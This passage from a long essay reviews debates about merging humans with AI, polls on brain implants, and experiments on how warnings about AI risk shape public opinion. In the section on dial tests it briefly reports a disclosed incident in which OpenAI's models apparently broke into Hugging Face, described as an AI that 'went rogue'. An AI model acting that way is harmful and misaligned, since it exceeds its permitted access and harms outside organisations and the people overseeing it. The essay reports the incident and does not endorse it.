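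Thiel did not commit himself to uploading or merging with AI in that exchange. He may have paused because "endure" is ambiguous for someone who hopes that people will become immortal, since it is unclear whether humanity would have endured if people no longer aged or had become partly machine. That is a fair question, but most listeners would expect him to say a quick "yes" before raising it.

### Does joining the machines solve the problem?

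Altman gives the fullest argument for merging. He says two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. If superhuman AI is certain to arrive, people will face a rival cleverer than themselves and would presumably lose. Making the two into "one team" removes the rivalry, so he calls a merge "probably our best-case scenario". Uploading goes further, since a mind running on a computer could in principle be copied, sped up and kept going after the body dies.

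The argument for merging depends on the claim that nobody can prevent superhuman AI, which many researchers reject. Some signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, and others signed the 2026 letter asking for the means to pace AI development. Neither document proposes merging as a remedy, nor does the 2023 statement on extinction. Altman himself has since talked of slowing AI down, which would give people options that his 2017 post hardly considered, even if it falls short of stopping AI.

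People who call AI a rival species also assume that it will want to dominate. The specialists in Field's survey disagreed about this, and people who expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own don't see it as a rival to merge with.

But if AI does have goals that conflict with ours, it isn't clear why connecting it to the brain would reconcile them. Each side could influence the other through the link, and the faster side would probably have most of the influence. Altman's own examples suggest this. He argues that the merge has begun because software already steers people, and he writes that he became "extremely addicted" to the internet until he made a real effort to resist.

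Kurzweil's millionfold expansion of intelligence raises a related doubt about whether the person survives. If the biological brain stays as it is while the whole becomes a million times more intelligent, the original brain supplies about a millionth of the total. Perhaps the person survives this, as a child with much simpler thoughts survives growing into an adult. Or perhaps the result is a machine with a small human part that it could do without. Better electrodes won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what makes someone the same person.

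The problem is more acute with uploading. If a computer could run a perfect copy of someone's mind while the original was still alive, there would be two of them, and the original would still die. Supporters can reply that the copy has every memory and trait that matters. People who are unconvinced will think uploading leaves behind a very good likeness of a person but doesn't keep that person alive.

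Others question the engineering or the ethics. Verdict quotes one commentator, Pearson, who points out that the brain's structure doesn't let a few contact points reach all of its areas. Another, Walsh, would be "surprised" if Neuralink's technology won ethical approval for use in healthy people.

Torres objects mainly to who would benefit. Uploaded people would depend entirely on whoever owned the computers that ran them, which is a serious concern even if the owners are kind. Torres is also certain that billionaires would keep everyone else out, citing their gated communities and bunkers. This argument is weaker, because rich people often make their money by selling new technology to as many customers as they can. But Musk's hope that implants will spread intelligence widely is no better supported, since an implant that needs brain surgery is likely to be expensive at first.

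### Medical promises and merger in the same message

Neuralink's patients are people with severe disabilities, and the public learns about the company mostly through their stories. The best known is Noland Arbaugh, who was paralysed from the neck down in an accident in 2016. *The Merge*, Vance's cover story for *LIFE* magazine, describes how Arbaugh received the company's first human implant in January 2024. The device reads signals from the part of his brain that controls movement, and he can now move a cursor, play chess and send messages by thinking.

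Vance writes that Arbaugh would have AI "fused right into his brain". That overstates what the implant does, which is let him control a computer. He still reads a chatbot's answer on a screen like everyone else. But readers encounter the headline, the patient and Musk's larger ambition together, and Arbaugh loved the idea of becoming a cyborg.

Musk also mixes medical uses with enhancement. In the 2018 interview he spoke of repairing spinal injuries and of mothers who forget their children. In June 2026 he reportedly promised to restore speech, sight and walking, and to provide "superhuman cybernetic abilities" (The News International's *Musk claims Neuralink could give humans superhuman abilities* (2026)). Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes the medical uses as a stepping stone for Musk. A poll that asked only whether people approve of Neuralink would therefore be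 close to useless, since we couldn't tell whether they had the medical uses or the enhancement in mind.

### What Americans think of brain implants

Pew Research Center surveyed 10,260 American adults from 1 to 7 November 2021 and asked about several uses for a chip in the brain. Its report *AI and Human Enhancement* gives the results.

| Use of a brain chip | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
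| Allow more movement for people who are paralysed | 77% | 8% | 14% |
| Turn thoughts into text | 32% | 34% | 32% |
| Search the internet by thought, without typing | 25% | 42% | 31% |
| Process information more quickly and accurately | 13% | 56% | 31% |

Chips to treat mental decline in old age also had majority support, at 64%. Most people welcome chips that restore an ability but are wary of using them to enhance one. The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others, because it shows the shares who called widespread use a good or bad idea for society rather than the shares who favoured or opposed a use, but the drop in support is too steep for wording alone to explain.

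Searching the internet by thought is probably the closest of the four to what Kurzweil and Musk describe, since it connects a brain directly to outside computers. It got 25% support, though the question didn't mention AI. When Pew asked people whether they would want a chip themselves to process information better, 20% wanted one and 78% did not.

People objected to the chips more on moral and social grounds than because they expected them to fail. About 62% of adults thought that widespread use would make people more productive at work, and 56% called it a bad idea, so at least 18% must have held both views. Many had moral objections, with 63% saying that such chips meddle with nature and cross a line. Some 57% expected widespread use to widen the gap between rich and poor, and only 10% expected it to narrow the gap. On this point the public was much closer to Torres than to Musk.

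Among highly religious Americans, 68% thought chips for enhancement were a bad idea for society and 7% a good one, compared with 44% and 20% of the least religious. Men were more likely than women to call them a good idea (20% against 6%). No more than a third of any group that Pew compared by sex, familiarity or religious commitment wanted a chip.

Among Americans, 59% said chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off, and 53% said the same if no surgery were involved, which Subsense is attempting. These figures may include people who would still dislike the chips, only less strongly, so the 59% should not be read as the share who would accept a chip with an off switch.

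An off switch might not matter much if the purpose of the chip is to keep pace, because a worker who turned it off would fall behind colleagues who left theirs on. Six in ten respondents said most people would feel pressure to get an implant if chips became common.

### How far these answers apply to merging and uploading

Pew asked people about a chip that would help them think faster, a year before ChatGPT appeared. It did not present the leaders' argument that the alternative might be to live like monkeys in a zoo. Some of the 78% who refused might accept an implant if they believed that people without one would have no work or no say. Others might ask why anybody was building machines that could put people in that position. Pew's figures don't show which response would be more common.

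Later polling is more limited. In July 2024, months after Arbaugh's operation, YouGov reported that 20% of people across 17 countries and territories would consider having a chip in their brain, with men (25%) more open to it than women (15%) (Simeon (2024), in *Computer chip technology*). The match with Pew's 20% is probably a coincidence, because "would consider" implies less commitment than "would want", and a person who has just read about Neuralink's trial may be thinking of a cure for paralysis.

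In 2016, 32% of Americans told Pew that they would want a chip to improve their mental abilities, according to McKnight's Senior Living, and 20% wanted one in 2021. The apparent fall may be due to a change in Pew's wording, because the 2016 question described a "much improved" ability to concentrate and process information, which could have made the chip more appealing.

These polls are even less informative about uploading. The other enhancements in Pew's 2021 survey were gene editing for babies and robotic suits that add physical strength, and views on those are little guide to views on leaving the body altogether. People who think a chip crosses a line would presumably object even more strongly to uploading. But a dying person might see it as a last chance to live, which makes it resemble the medical uses that most people support. Only questions that describe uploading directly can settle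 this. The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to artificial minds, includes the subject in its surveys.

### Hearing of the idea and hearing of the plan

In a 2021 Pew survey, 5% of Americans said they had heard a lot about brain chips for enhancement, and 32% had heard a little. Of those who had heard at least a little, 19% called the idea good for society and 55% called it bad. Pew's totals imply that among those who had heard nothing, about 10% called it good and about 57% called it bad. People who had heard of the chips were nearly twice as likely to approve and less likely to be undecided, but only slightly less likely to object. Hearing about the chips may not have caused these differences, since people who like new technology are also more likely to read about it.

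The 37% who had heard of such chips had not necessarily heard that the head of any company wants people to merge with AI, which neither Pew's question nor YouGov's measured. Someone can know about Arbaugh's chess games without having heard of Musk's "symbiosis", or use ChatGPT every day without learning that its maker's chief executive would love to upload his brain. News reports can obscure this difference. Gizmodo presented Pew's 13% as the share who favoured the kind of implants "espoused by Musk and others", although the question was about faster thinking, not Musk's reasons for wanting it.

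Most reactions to named leaders come from commentators, and the most prominent ones are hostile. In the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Heer concludes from the Thiel interview that Thiel and his fellow billionaires are "sick of the human species", which is hard to reconcile with Thiel's answer that the species should survive. Torres warned in the same magazine that Altman doesn't expect humanity to keep its current form for long.

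The broadest audience may belong to Kim Komando, whose consumer technology programme runs on more than 510 American radio stations. In *Musk wants a chip in your skull*, Komando (2026) tells readers that three men have a plan for the inside of their heads and that "nobody asked you". She also writes in the headline that Altman "paid to have his brain uploaded" and that Thiel paused when asked whether humans should survive. Nobody has uploaded Altman's brain, and the headline omits that Thiel then said yes. People who first hear of merging with machines from this piece learn that powerful men want it, but not that Musk and Altman present it as a way for humanity to survive.

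## Randomised experiments on AI messages and messengers

A poll can show that people who have heard warnings about AI are more afraid of it, but it can't show whether the warnings caused the fear, because people who are already afraid may pay more attention to warnings. If researchers choose at random who reads a warning, readers and non-readers will be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the warning.

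### Extinction headlines and present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often argue that talk of future catastrophe distracts from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, all from the United States except 1,500 from Britain in the second experiment.

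Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with the opening lines beneath them, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the harm it does now, or its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, all of them real, in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' reading would differ in content but not in style. Participants then rated whether AI could cause certain outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

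The table shows how far the extinction headlines moved the average rating.

| What participants rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
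| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would make three or four look true even if all were false (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they corrected for the number of tests. Only three figures in the table remain statistically significant after the correction. Two are the five-point ratings of existential catastrophe, and the third is the +0.18 for present harms in the first experiment, which is the opposite of what distraction would produce.

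These effects are small. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point on the five-point scale and nobody else moved.

If the headlines distracted people, ratings of present harms should have fallen. The only hint of this is the 0.42-point drop in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the corrected significance threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The published P-values imply that the third experiment is consistent with an effect of between −0.18 and +0.40 on the impact rating, and a similar range for likelihood. So brief exposure to extinction headlines probably did not lower those ratings, and if it did, the drop was at most about a fifth of a point out of ten.

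However, separate ratings are a weak test of distraction because participants can rate both dangers highly, whereas research budgets and lawmakers' time are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, accepts that the result is evidence against one danger distracting individuals from the other. It adds that whether funding, expertise and regulators' attention are diverted remains an open question, which an experiment on individual readers could hardly answer.

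In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks than about future catastrophes, but the main results are about belief rather than worry. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than of causing present harms, and thought the catastrophe less likely. But when they rated how much each would matter if it happened, they gave the two about the same rating. Many of them were probably rating both simply as "something bad", since it is hard to believe that people think the end of humanity would matter about as much as misinformation. The Future of Life Institute's respondents seem to have done the same when they gave six different risks almost the same score.

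### Whole articles

In May 2024, researchers tested a longer message than a headline by giving American adults a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version predicted that AI would bring better medicine, more efficient work, safer streets and lessons fitted to each child. The other covered the same subjects but predicted the worst. A control group read only a definition of AI.

| Seven-point rating | Change after the hopeful article | Change after the gloomy article |
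|---|---|---|
| AI's future effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear change | +0.21 |

The gloomy article had at least twice the effect of the hopeful one. It also made readers slightly less confident that science solves more problems than it creates, while the hopeful article did not raise that confidence. The length of the message may matter a good deal. In an earlier experiment, 55% of people who read a single sentence warning that AI could "spell the end of humanity" supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who did not read it.

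The exact effect sizes are doubtful because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The control group ended with 1,330 people, and the other two with only 829 and 877. If the groups started out equal, about a third of the people given an article were removed. Those who remained were the more patient readers, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike. This probably doesn't account for the whole fall of 0.80, but it could have made the fall look larger or smaller than it was.

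Neither article was mainly about extinction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used material closer to that subject: unedited excerpts from three published articles on catastrophic risks and other major harms, which they called the "Doomsday" packet. One passage suggests that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After reading the packet, 97 Americans viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing.

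Hou and colleagues report the evidence as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if opinion changed than if it did not. For opinions about AI's effect on society, the factor was 147,324, so we can be nearly certain that answers changed, though the change may have been small. The evidence was inconclusive for opinions on whether humans might lose control of AI, the central concern in most extinction warnings.

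Hou and colleagues compared readers' answers after the Doomsday packet with the same readers' earlier answers, not with another group's, so some of the change may come from taking the survey twice or from guessing what the researchers hoped to find. They included the packet only to check that one reading session could shift anyone's views.

Their main experiment tested wording on 718 other participants. Half read texts that described AI in human terms, for example saying that nobody understands how AI systems "think", and the rest read matching texts in mechanical terms. The wording made almost no difference to what they thought of AI. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) did find an effect of wording. Among 862 readers of an article, machine-like language modestly raised trust in AI, as did presenting AI as progress. For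 a writer who wants to alarm or reassure people about AI, the claims probably matter more than the wording.

### From opinion to action, and two months later

The largest experiment with a follow-up concerns jobs. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement about AI and automation by an invented politician, while a control group read none. In the hopeful version, the politician expected higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. In the gloomy version, the politician expected fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two.

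In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows percentage-point changes from those levels.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | −2.6 | −3.0 |
| Gloomy | +6.7 | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 |

The gloomy statement produced the biggest rise in demand for intervention but did not change willingness to sign the petition. Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI makes people less willing to mobilise therefore goes too far for warnings. Fiske found a similar gap between wanting somebody to act on nuclear weapons and being ready to act oneself. Across the whole sample, nearly 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did when the survey ended with a link to the real petition on Change.org.

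The statements mainly changed the views of people who initially disagreed with them. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among participants who had been optimistic about AI, and the optimistic one reduced support for intervention only among pessimists. Zaller's theory predicts the reverse, that people resist messages that conflict with their leanings. One possible reason is that the politician was invented, so participants had nobody to rally behind or against. Another is that people who were already worried about jobs had little room to become more worried.

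About two months later, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and no longer found a difference between the groups' policy views. By then Donald Trump had won an election and the German government had fallen, which gave people other things to think about. The follow-up was also too small to rule out a weaker effect. If the returning participants were spread across the groups as before, a difference of less than about 4.8 points could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would probably have detected the original 6.7-point difference but could have missed one half that size.

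Experiments like this one also ensure that people receive the message, in Zaller's sense. Participants could not continue until they had answered questions about the statement correctly, so everyone in the gloomy group had taken it in. Outside a survey, most people would never see it. If 30% did and the effect on them was the same, support for intervention would rise by about two points in the whole population (0.30 × 6.7), and the follow-up suggests that even this would not last long without repetition. But the news repeats famous warnings many times, and none of these experiments tested a message repeated in that way.

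### Telling people that scientists agree

A warning may carry more weight if readers learn that most experts share it. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* describes two preregistered experiments, published in February 2026, that applied the gateway belief model to AI. Participants who read that scientists agreed came to perceive more agreement among them. This perception was associated with more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, which were in turn associated with greater support for AI research and greater willingness to raise awareness.

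That is an indirect effect, which is easy to overinterpret. Suppose a message makes people see more agreement among experts, which raises support by two points, but also lowers support by two points because some people dislike hearing what experts want them to think. The indirect effect through perceived agreement is two points, but the total effect is zero. The evidence for the later links is also weaker than for the first, as in van der Linden and colleagues' climate experiment.

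The message worked more through beliefs about AI among people with little confidence that scientists can work together well, and more through hope among people with greater confidence.

All of this concerned AI that does good, and there are reasons to doubt that it carries over to warnings. News that researchers agree on a danger would probably not inspire hope, so one of the two routes would be missing, and any fear that replaced hope might have a different effect. "Support for AI research" would also be an ambiguous measure, because someone who accepts that AI could kill everyone may want much more research on safety and much less on making AI powerful.

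### Scientists, journalists and companies

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested whether the source of a message about AI affected the opinions of 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI cuts energy use, others read that it uses as much energy as whole countries, and a control group read neither. They randomly attributed each message to either a scientist or a news outlet. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100.

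| Message | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a news outlet delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI is bad for the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The message's content moved opinion by 20 points or more, and the messenger moved it by two at most. Of the many other outcomes, the messenger affected only one, the appeal of a fridge with built-in AI. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such result.

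The journalist in this experiment was reporting what scientists had found, so both versions relied on scientists' authority. The comparison shows that a finding has nearly as much influence when a journalist reports it as when a scientist does. It doesn't show that the speaker is irrelevant, and the experiment didn't test messages from a chief executive with a product to sell.

The messages did affect opinions beyond their subject. Bad news about energy lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, which suggests that they lump AI's various dangers together. The same news lowered belief that AI is good for the environment by 29.4 points, but raised support for environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. Reading any of the messages also made people feel less informed about the subject, perhaps because it raised a question they hadn't known existed.

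A smaller experiment found that the messenger can matter in an unexpected direction. In *Expertise and emotion*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) presented 102 students in China with invented negative posts about AI on the social network Weibo. The posts appeared under profiles modelled on real influencers, without their names or photographs. Some profiles were of recognised experts, including scientists and executives of AI companies, and others were of people with little claim to expertise.

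In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, students rated AI as more useful and easier to use after negative posts from experts than after negative posts from other sources. Maybe an expert's complaint reminds readers that clever people spend their lives on AI. That would fit the suspicion that warnings from AI developers also work as advertisements, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. No group read no posts at all, so we can't tell whether the experts made AI look better or the other sources made it look worse. The posts were also short complaints written with ChatGPT, not warnings of extinction. More emotional posts affected the students' anxiety about AI regardless of who had sent them.

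*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) has the best design for comparing several messengers. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults looked for 40 seconds at a mock Weibo post about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources: scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media, a popular science influencer, or an AI. The risk was either visible or invisible, making 12 versions. Participants rated the post's credibility and their fear of AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading.

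This comparison between scientists and companies is missing elsewhere. Zhang has published the raw data, but no article with the results seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Small differences between sources will be hard to interpret because each source had about 106 readers. Two sources would have to differ by more than a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) before chance became an unlikely explanation.

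Mitts and Raviv (2024), in *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, varied the content and source of media messages in a representative survey of Americans. The messages covered racial bias, automation and the social effects of language models, and the main outcome was support for regulation. The abstract describes this design but reports no findings, so it does not yet add evidence on which messengers are persuasive.

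### The words of real leaders

Invented messages let researchers control every word, but they leave out the speaker's fame, face and existing reputation with the audience, which are most of what makes a leader's statement distinctive. Few studies have used real statements, and each has a flaw that invented texts avoid.

*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) asked American voters whether they agreed with five real quotations. Its sponsor, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws.

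| Who said it | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI will bring enormous gains through faster scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House AI adviser | The US must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
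| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

Toscano and Stone removed the speakers' names from the quotations, so the results reflect only the wording and can't show whether Altman's name would have helped or hurt. The pope's sentence may have come first because he asks only that developers have a conscience, which is hard to oppose. Altman's promise of scientific progress did better than Andreessen's talk of duty, and fewer people rejected it (18% against 31%). None of the five quotations mentions extinction.

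The Existential Risk Observatory tested warnings of extinction with the speakers' names attached. In April 2023 it showed real news items to seven groups of 50 Americans, and asked them before and after to name likely causes of human extinction. Awareness of AI as a cause rose in 48% of those who saw the computer scientist Stuart Russell on CNN and 48% of those who read Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*. The figure was 52% for an item from *The Economist* and around 30% for two from Fox News. Yudkowsky's readers also raised their estimate of the chance of extinction by 11 points on average, the largest rise of any group.

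The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since over 80% of participants had some trust in the more effective outlets, compared with about 58% for Fox News. That may be true, but the items also differed in almost every other way. For example, one of the Fox News items was about the White House's response to concerns about AI and did not focus on a scientist. With 50 people per group, the gap between 48% and 30% could also be due to chance.

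A worse problem is that every participant saw an item about AI. Someone who has just watched a professor warn about AI on television, and is then asked to list possible causes of extinction for the second time in one sitting, will naturally think of AI. Their answer shows that they remember what they saw a few minutes ago, but not that they believe it or would give the same answer a month later.

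Only Field randomly assigned people to read real texts, and the readers were AI experts, not members of the public. They received a neutral article or a warning by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Opinions barely changed, but each text had only about 28 readers, so the study can't rule out a moderate effect. Experts also have counterarguments ready. One complained that a text's forecast of steady leaps in computing reminded them of Kurzweil's books.

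Many people encounter technology leaders through video, but a planned video trial will not help show how leaders' statements shape opinion. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a plan in June 2026 to show three videos to 1,500 people. The videos are economics lessons, one on technology that replaces workers, one on technology that makes them more productive, and one on a theorem unrelated to AI. The plan names no AI leader as a speaker, and the registry has no results.

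A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could show three groups the same real warning by Dario Amodei, attributing it to him by name and job title for one group, to a university scientist for another, and to no one for the third, then question everyone again some months later. The test would be expensive because messenger effects may be small, and small effects take large samples to detect. Each group would need about 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.03² people, or roughly 4,400, to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two groups when opinion is evenly split. Three groups would take about 13,000 people, more than Battiston and colleagues recruited in three countries.

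## Message tests and a before-and-after study of a public talk

Campaigners who must decide what to say next month cannot wait for an experiment with 13,000 people, so they usually rely on quicker tests, in which people compare slogans, react to a script, or answer the same questions before and after a talk. Three recent studies of this kind are closer to real persuasion than most of the experiments, because they test messages that somebody wants to use. They are weaker evidence of cause and effect, because none of them compared people who received a message with similar people who did not.

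### Messages that people say would make them act

For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 American adults on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. The researchers came from the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the campaign agency Blue State, and they say they want to mobilise the public behind rules for AI.

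Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the messages, picked at random, and asked which was the strongest and which was the weakest reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Respondents did not have to take any action, so "mobilisation" in the results means their own guess about what would get them to act.

Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling. Its advantage is that respondents can't call every message important. Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people chose it as the weakest from the number of times they chose it as the strongest, then divide by its appearances. A message chosen as the strongest 1,200 times and the weakest 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or about +0.17. Since every question produces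 one strongest and one weakest choice, the scores of all 18 messages add up to zero, and one theme can do well only if another does badly.

Jobs came first and children second. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk had the lowest score overall. It came last or second-last in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, contrary to the abstract's claim that it came last in every group.

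A message can rank low and still motivate people, because one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had made people eager to act. The result is useful to a campaigner who has room for one sentence on a leaflet, but it doesn't show that warnings of extinction put anyone off or leave people unmoved.

Three messages are also a small sample of what one could say about a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message, about someone whose AI therapist made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average rises to zero. Another writer's three sentences about extinction might have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues kept the messages similar in length, tried several styles of argument, and concluded that the theme matters more than the style. For jobs and children, plain statements of the risk did better than appeals to consensus, which is mildly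 discouraging for applying the gateway belief model to AI.

### Why extinction did badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations from psychology. People defend themselves against reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these explanations holds for AI.

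The explanation about death fits the researchers' own results poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also kill many people, yet messages about them did better than messages about existential risk. Messages about children did well too, and participants in the focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers whose suicides made the news because of their conversations with chatbots. People seem able to face death in a message if they can picture it. The third explanation, about personal relevance, therefore looks the most promising.

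Campaigners did build a movement against nuclear war, though it was once just as remote from daily life. Trippenbach and colleagues say that many people in the early 1980s remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That may explain why the danger felt real to them. But even a vivid danger doesn't guarantee action, as Fiske's review found that very few Americans did anything about nuclear war.

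The same doubt applies to jobs, the winning theme. People in the focus groups cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who picks the jobs message as the strongest reason to sign a petition may enrol in a course instead of signing. Battiston and colleagues found that even people who said they would sign their petition often didn't. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, cites a randomised British trial in which extinction again came last, with 14 points out of 100. But environmental harm came top in that trial, and jobs scored only 58.

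Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches as their one measure of what people did rather than what they said they would do. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with searches about AI and suicide after the news of Raine's death. This suggests that one family's story led more people to look up AI regulation than a statement signed by famous scientists and executives had. Searches are a crude measure, though, because a person can read about the statement in a newspaper and worry about it without searching for it on Google.

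The researchers advise starting with harms that people already recognise and using the resulting pressure to win rules, such as testing before release and independent audits, that would also guard against catastrophe. They admit that such a campaign might win only age limits for chatbots and then stall. Their message test can't be used to judge how likely that is, because it measured which message people preferred and not which laws they would later support.

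### Leaders' warnings and a real incident

Engagious, an American firm that tests messages for political and business clients, used dial tests to study whether people find the case for catastrophic risk believable. According to Engagious' *Dial Testing Group vs. Focus Group*, each participant turns a dial between 0 and 100 to show how much they agree with or like what they are hearing. A computer reads every dial once a second and displays the group's average, and a moderator later asks about the peaks and dips.

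The readings don't depend on memory, and because they are anonymous, a talkative participant has less influence on them than on a discussion. But averaging them hides disagreement. If half the group is at 90 and the other half at 10, the screen shows 50, the same as if nobody cared either way.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. Each round had groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The script began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to future catastrophes and ended with proposals for regulation.

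In the first round, the script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of a real incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Engagious reports that the change had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that participants no longer dismissed the future risks as scaremongering.

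Engagious does not report how many people took part, what scores they gave or who paid for the tests. Its stated aim was only to understand how people react to messages about AI risk, but it calls the script against regulation the "opposition script", which suggests a client who favours regulation. The firm's groups can be small. Axios' *Focus groups* (2025) describes an unrelated Engagious project with 11 swing voters in Georgia. In a group that size, one person turning the dial from 50 to 100 raises the average by 4.5 points, so "sizable" is hard to interpret without the numbers.

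The incident happened between rounds, but Engagious also changed its script. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done badly because users didn't feel dumber, and replaced it with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which did much better. The new script also admitted that the danger sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by naming *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Any of these changes, or a difference in who was in the groups, could have made the later groups more receptive.

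Even so, it makes sense that an incident would persuade people who had dismissed the leaders' statements. News of the break-in also came from a company, OpenAI, which disclosed it on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). But the admission went against the company's interest, which makes it more credible than a forecast that could also serve as advertising. The test can't separate this explanation from a simpler one, that people more readily believe in something that has already happened.

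The test also can't show which leader was the problem, because the three names appeared together. Perhaps conservatives distrusted one of them and ignored the rest, or perhaps they would have dismissed the same warning from anyone.

Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident before they arrived, though OpenAI had disclosed it more than three weeks earlier and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter had come out soon after. A small group can't give a reliable estimate of national awareness, but news that alarms people inside the industry can evidently fail to reach many others.

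In the first round, participants supported all six of the script's policy proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The proposals included government testing of AI systems, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter export controls on chips. If that holds more widely, campaigners can win support for these measures without convincing people that AI could kill everyone. Conservatives were more willing to accept particular rules than "more regulation" in general, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Some conservative men worried that China would not hold back if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement.

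Engagious also tested an optimistic script opposing regulation. Participants did not believe many of its promises about longer lives, more food and a richer economy, and they rejected the idea of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Company leaders often make promises of this kind, so the results are discouraging for them too. But if the client does favour regulation, it had no reason to want this script to be as strong as possible.

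### An hour of argument at Harvard

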